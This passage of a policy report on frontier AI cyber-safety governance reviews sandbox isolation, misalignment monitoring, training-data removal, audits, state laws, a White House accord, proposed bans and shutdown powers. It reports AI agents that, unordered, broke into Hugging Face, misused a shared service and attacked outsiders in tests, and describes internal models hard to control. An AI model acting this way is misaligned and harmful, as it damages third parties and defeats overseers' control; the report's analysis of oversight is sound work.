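The training changes directly address one cause of the July attack, which was that agents with impossible tasks had little incentive to give up. Isolation and monitoring should help even if the training fails. But OpenAI had also tested the sandbox that failed in July, and several of the improvements were unfinished when it described them. Its August reports include no results from an attack on the finished system by a capable group of agents. Such results would be much better evidence than a list of controls.

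OpenAI also promised to recommend security controls to outside organisations that run risky tests. Such advice would have been useful at AISI, where agents had open internet access and no instruction to leave outsiders alone.

### Removing cyberattack material from training

Moonshot AI tried a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing cyberattack material from the model's training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but even the reduced score was far above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

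Moonshot published the model's parameters in November. Removing training data is one of the few safeguards a developer can apply to an open-weight model in advance. It works whoever starts the attack, because it leaves the model with less knowledge. However, a determined user with enough money could train the missing knowledge back in. The small drop in the score suggests that a model can learn much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming.

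| Measure | Outside users | Company's own agents | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos | Yes | Not through access rules | No malicious cyber activity found up to August, but Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in AISI's tests |
| OpenAI's refusals and stricter limits for flagged users | Yes | Often off in tests of maximum ability | OpenAI's own jailbreak tests |
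| OpenAI's misalignment monitoring | Yes, when Astra uses tools | Yes | Would have caught the July agents early, but Astra is harder to monitor |
| OpenAI's isolation of tests | No | Yes | No published test of the finished system |
| Moonshot's removal of training data | Yes | Yes | Hacking score of 81% instead of 90.5% |

### Defenders and open-weight models

Restrictions on AI models' hacking ability also affect people who defend systems. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model to analyse the July attack because commercial models refused. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

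Tiered release partly answers this objection, because defenders can apply for the less restricted model. But they have to apply before an emergency, and a small hospital's only technician is less likely to apply, or to qualify, than a security company. A provider could pre-approve hospitals and utilities, or let established security firms act for them. Moonshot instead withholds the same knowledge from everyone, although the loss to defenders is presumably as modest as the loss to attackers.

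The second objection is that criminals can avoid all of a provider's controls by using open-weight models. This is true, and well-meaning users of these models lose the same controls. A company that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own computers gets no monitoring from Moonshot, so nobody will notice its agent attacking a stranger unless the company monitors the agent.

Provider controls still matter because the most capable models are closed. These controls give defenders some time and protect against attacks that closed models start without orders. California's legislature acknowledged the limit of this approach in SB 53's findings, writing that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

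### Who checks the companies

Companies largely set and judge their own safety rules. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, but lets the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards in it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is insufficient. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives an example of the problem. OpenAI was revising its main safety document just as a model approached the document's highest level. Outsiders had no vote on the new version, although the old one may well have been out of date.

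The laws limit developers' self-judgement in some ways. Both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and require developers to publish their reasons for any material change to their frameworks. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The fine is 0.2 per cent of that minimum, and the leading companies earn far more.

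Independent audits would be a stronger check. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required them every year from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the enacted law requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. New York's final act also omits audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois became the first state to require them. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

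A yearly audit could find the conditions that lead to an attack, even though it can't stop one that takes less than a week. OpenAI's monitors didn't cover its cyber evaluations, and agents had been misusing a shared service since the spring. An auditor who asked for a list of unmonitored tests or the record of recent alerts might have noticed either problem before July.

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to several, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

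- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The controls are meant partly to ensure that models do not access digital systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That phrase describes an attack that nobody ordered quite well, and it applies to a company's own agents as much as to its customers'. But the published dates include no deadline for reporting an attack or for the auditors to finish their work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses "police yourselves" to summarise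 part of the accord's terms.

That is slightly harsh now that the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors. How much the auditors help will depend on whether they can see internal tests, choose what to examine and publish what they find. METR's investigation of the July attack is a useful precedent, because METR reached its own conclusions about why the agents acted as they did, despite depending on OpenAI for access.

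### Bans and shutdown powers

Some politicians want to ban companies from building such systems. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill's definitions are broad enough to cover existing systems. As of early December, the bill had not become law.

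Such a ban would apply regardless of who started an attack, because it is based on what a system can do. If it had covered models like the one behind the July attack, building that model would have been illegal, and no one would have needed to decide afterwards whether anyone had ordered the break-in. The ban would do little about models that criminals had already downloaded or that other countries kept developing. It would also take capable models away from defenders. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That might slow the development of more dangerous agents, but it would not directly prohibit giving an existing agent a hacking test.

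Public Citizen and other nonprofits are suing to get a similar result. Their lawsuit of 12 November asks a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, so they don't have to show that a company intended an attack.

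A shutdown requirement is less drastic. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly shut down all copies under their control. This is one of the most useful abilities a developer can have in an attack that no one ordered. In August 2026, OpenAI was still developing tools to stop whole classes of tests. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they respond to critical incidents, but doesn't require them to be able to shut down their models.

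The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. These powers help when customers are misusing a model, but withdrawing it from the market doesn't stop agents in the developer's own laboratory.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company that considers a model too dangerous to release can keep it for its own staff, which protects the public from criminals who would have used it as customers. The July attacks, which nobody ordered, show why this isn't enough, since most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that no customer had ever used.

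On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees think these control problems can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

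The report relies on insiders, and outsiders can't check how serious the failures in these tests were. But Anthropic's response is right, because its own staff may give a powerful internal model access to valuable code, large amounts of computing power and other agents, often with fewer restrictions than a customer would face. Keeping the model secret also means fewer independent researchers can look for its weaknesses.

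One advantage of internal use is that the company can see every agent and turn them all off. To benefit, it has to monitor its staff's agents at least as closely as its customers' and give someone the authority and tools to stop them. The quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires are one of the few routine ways a government can learn whether a company is doing this, but the law exempts them from public records requests.
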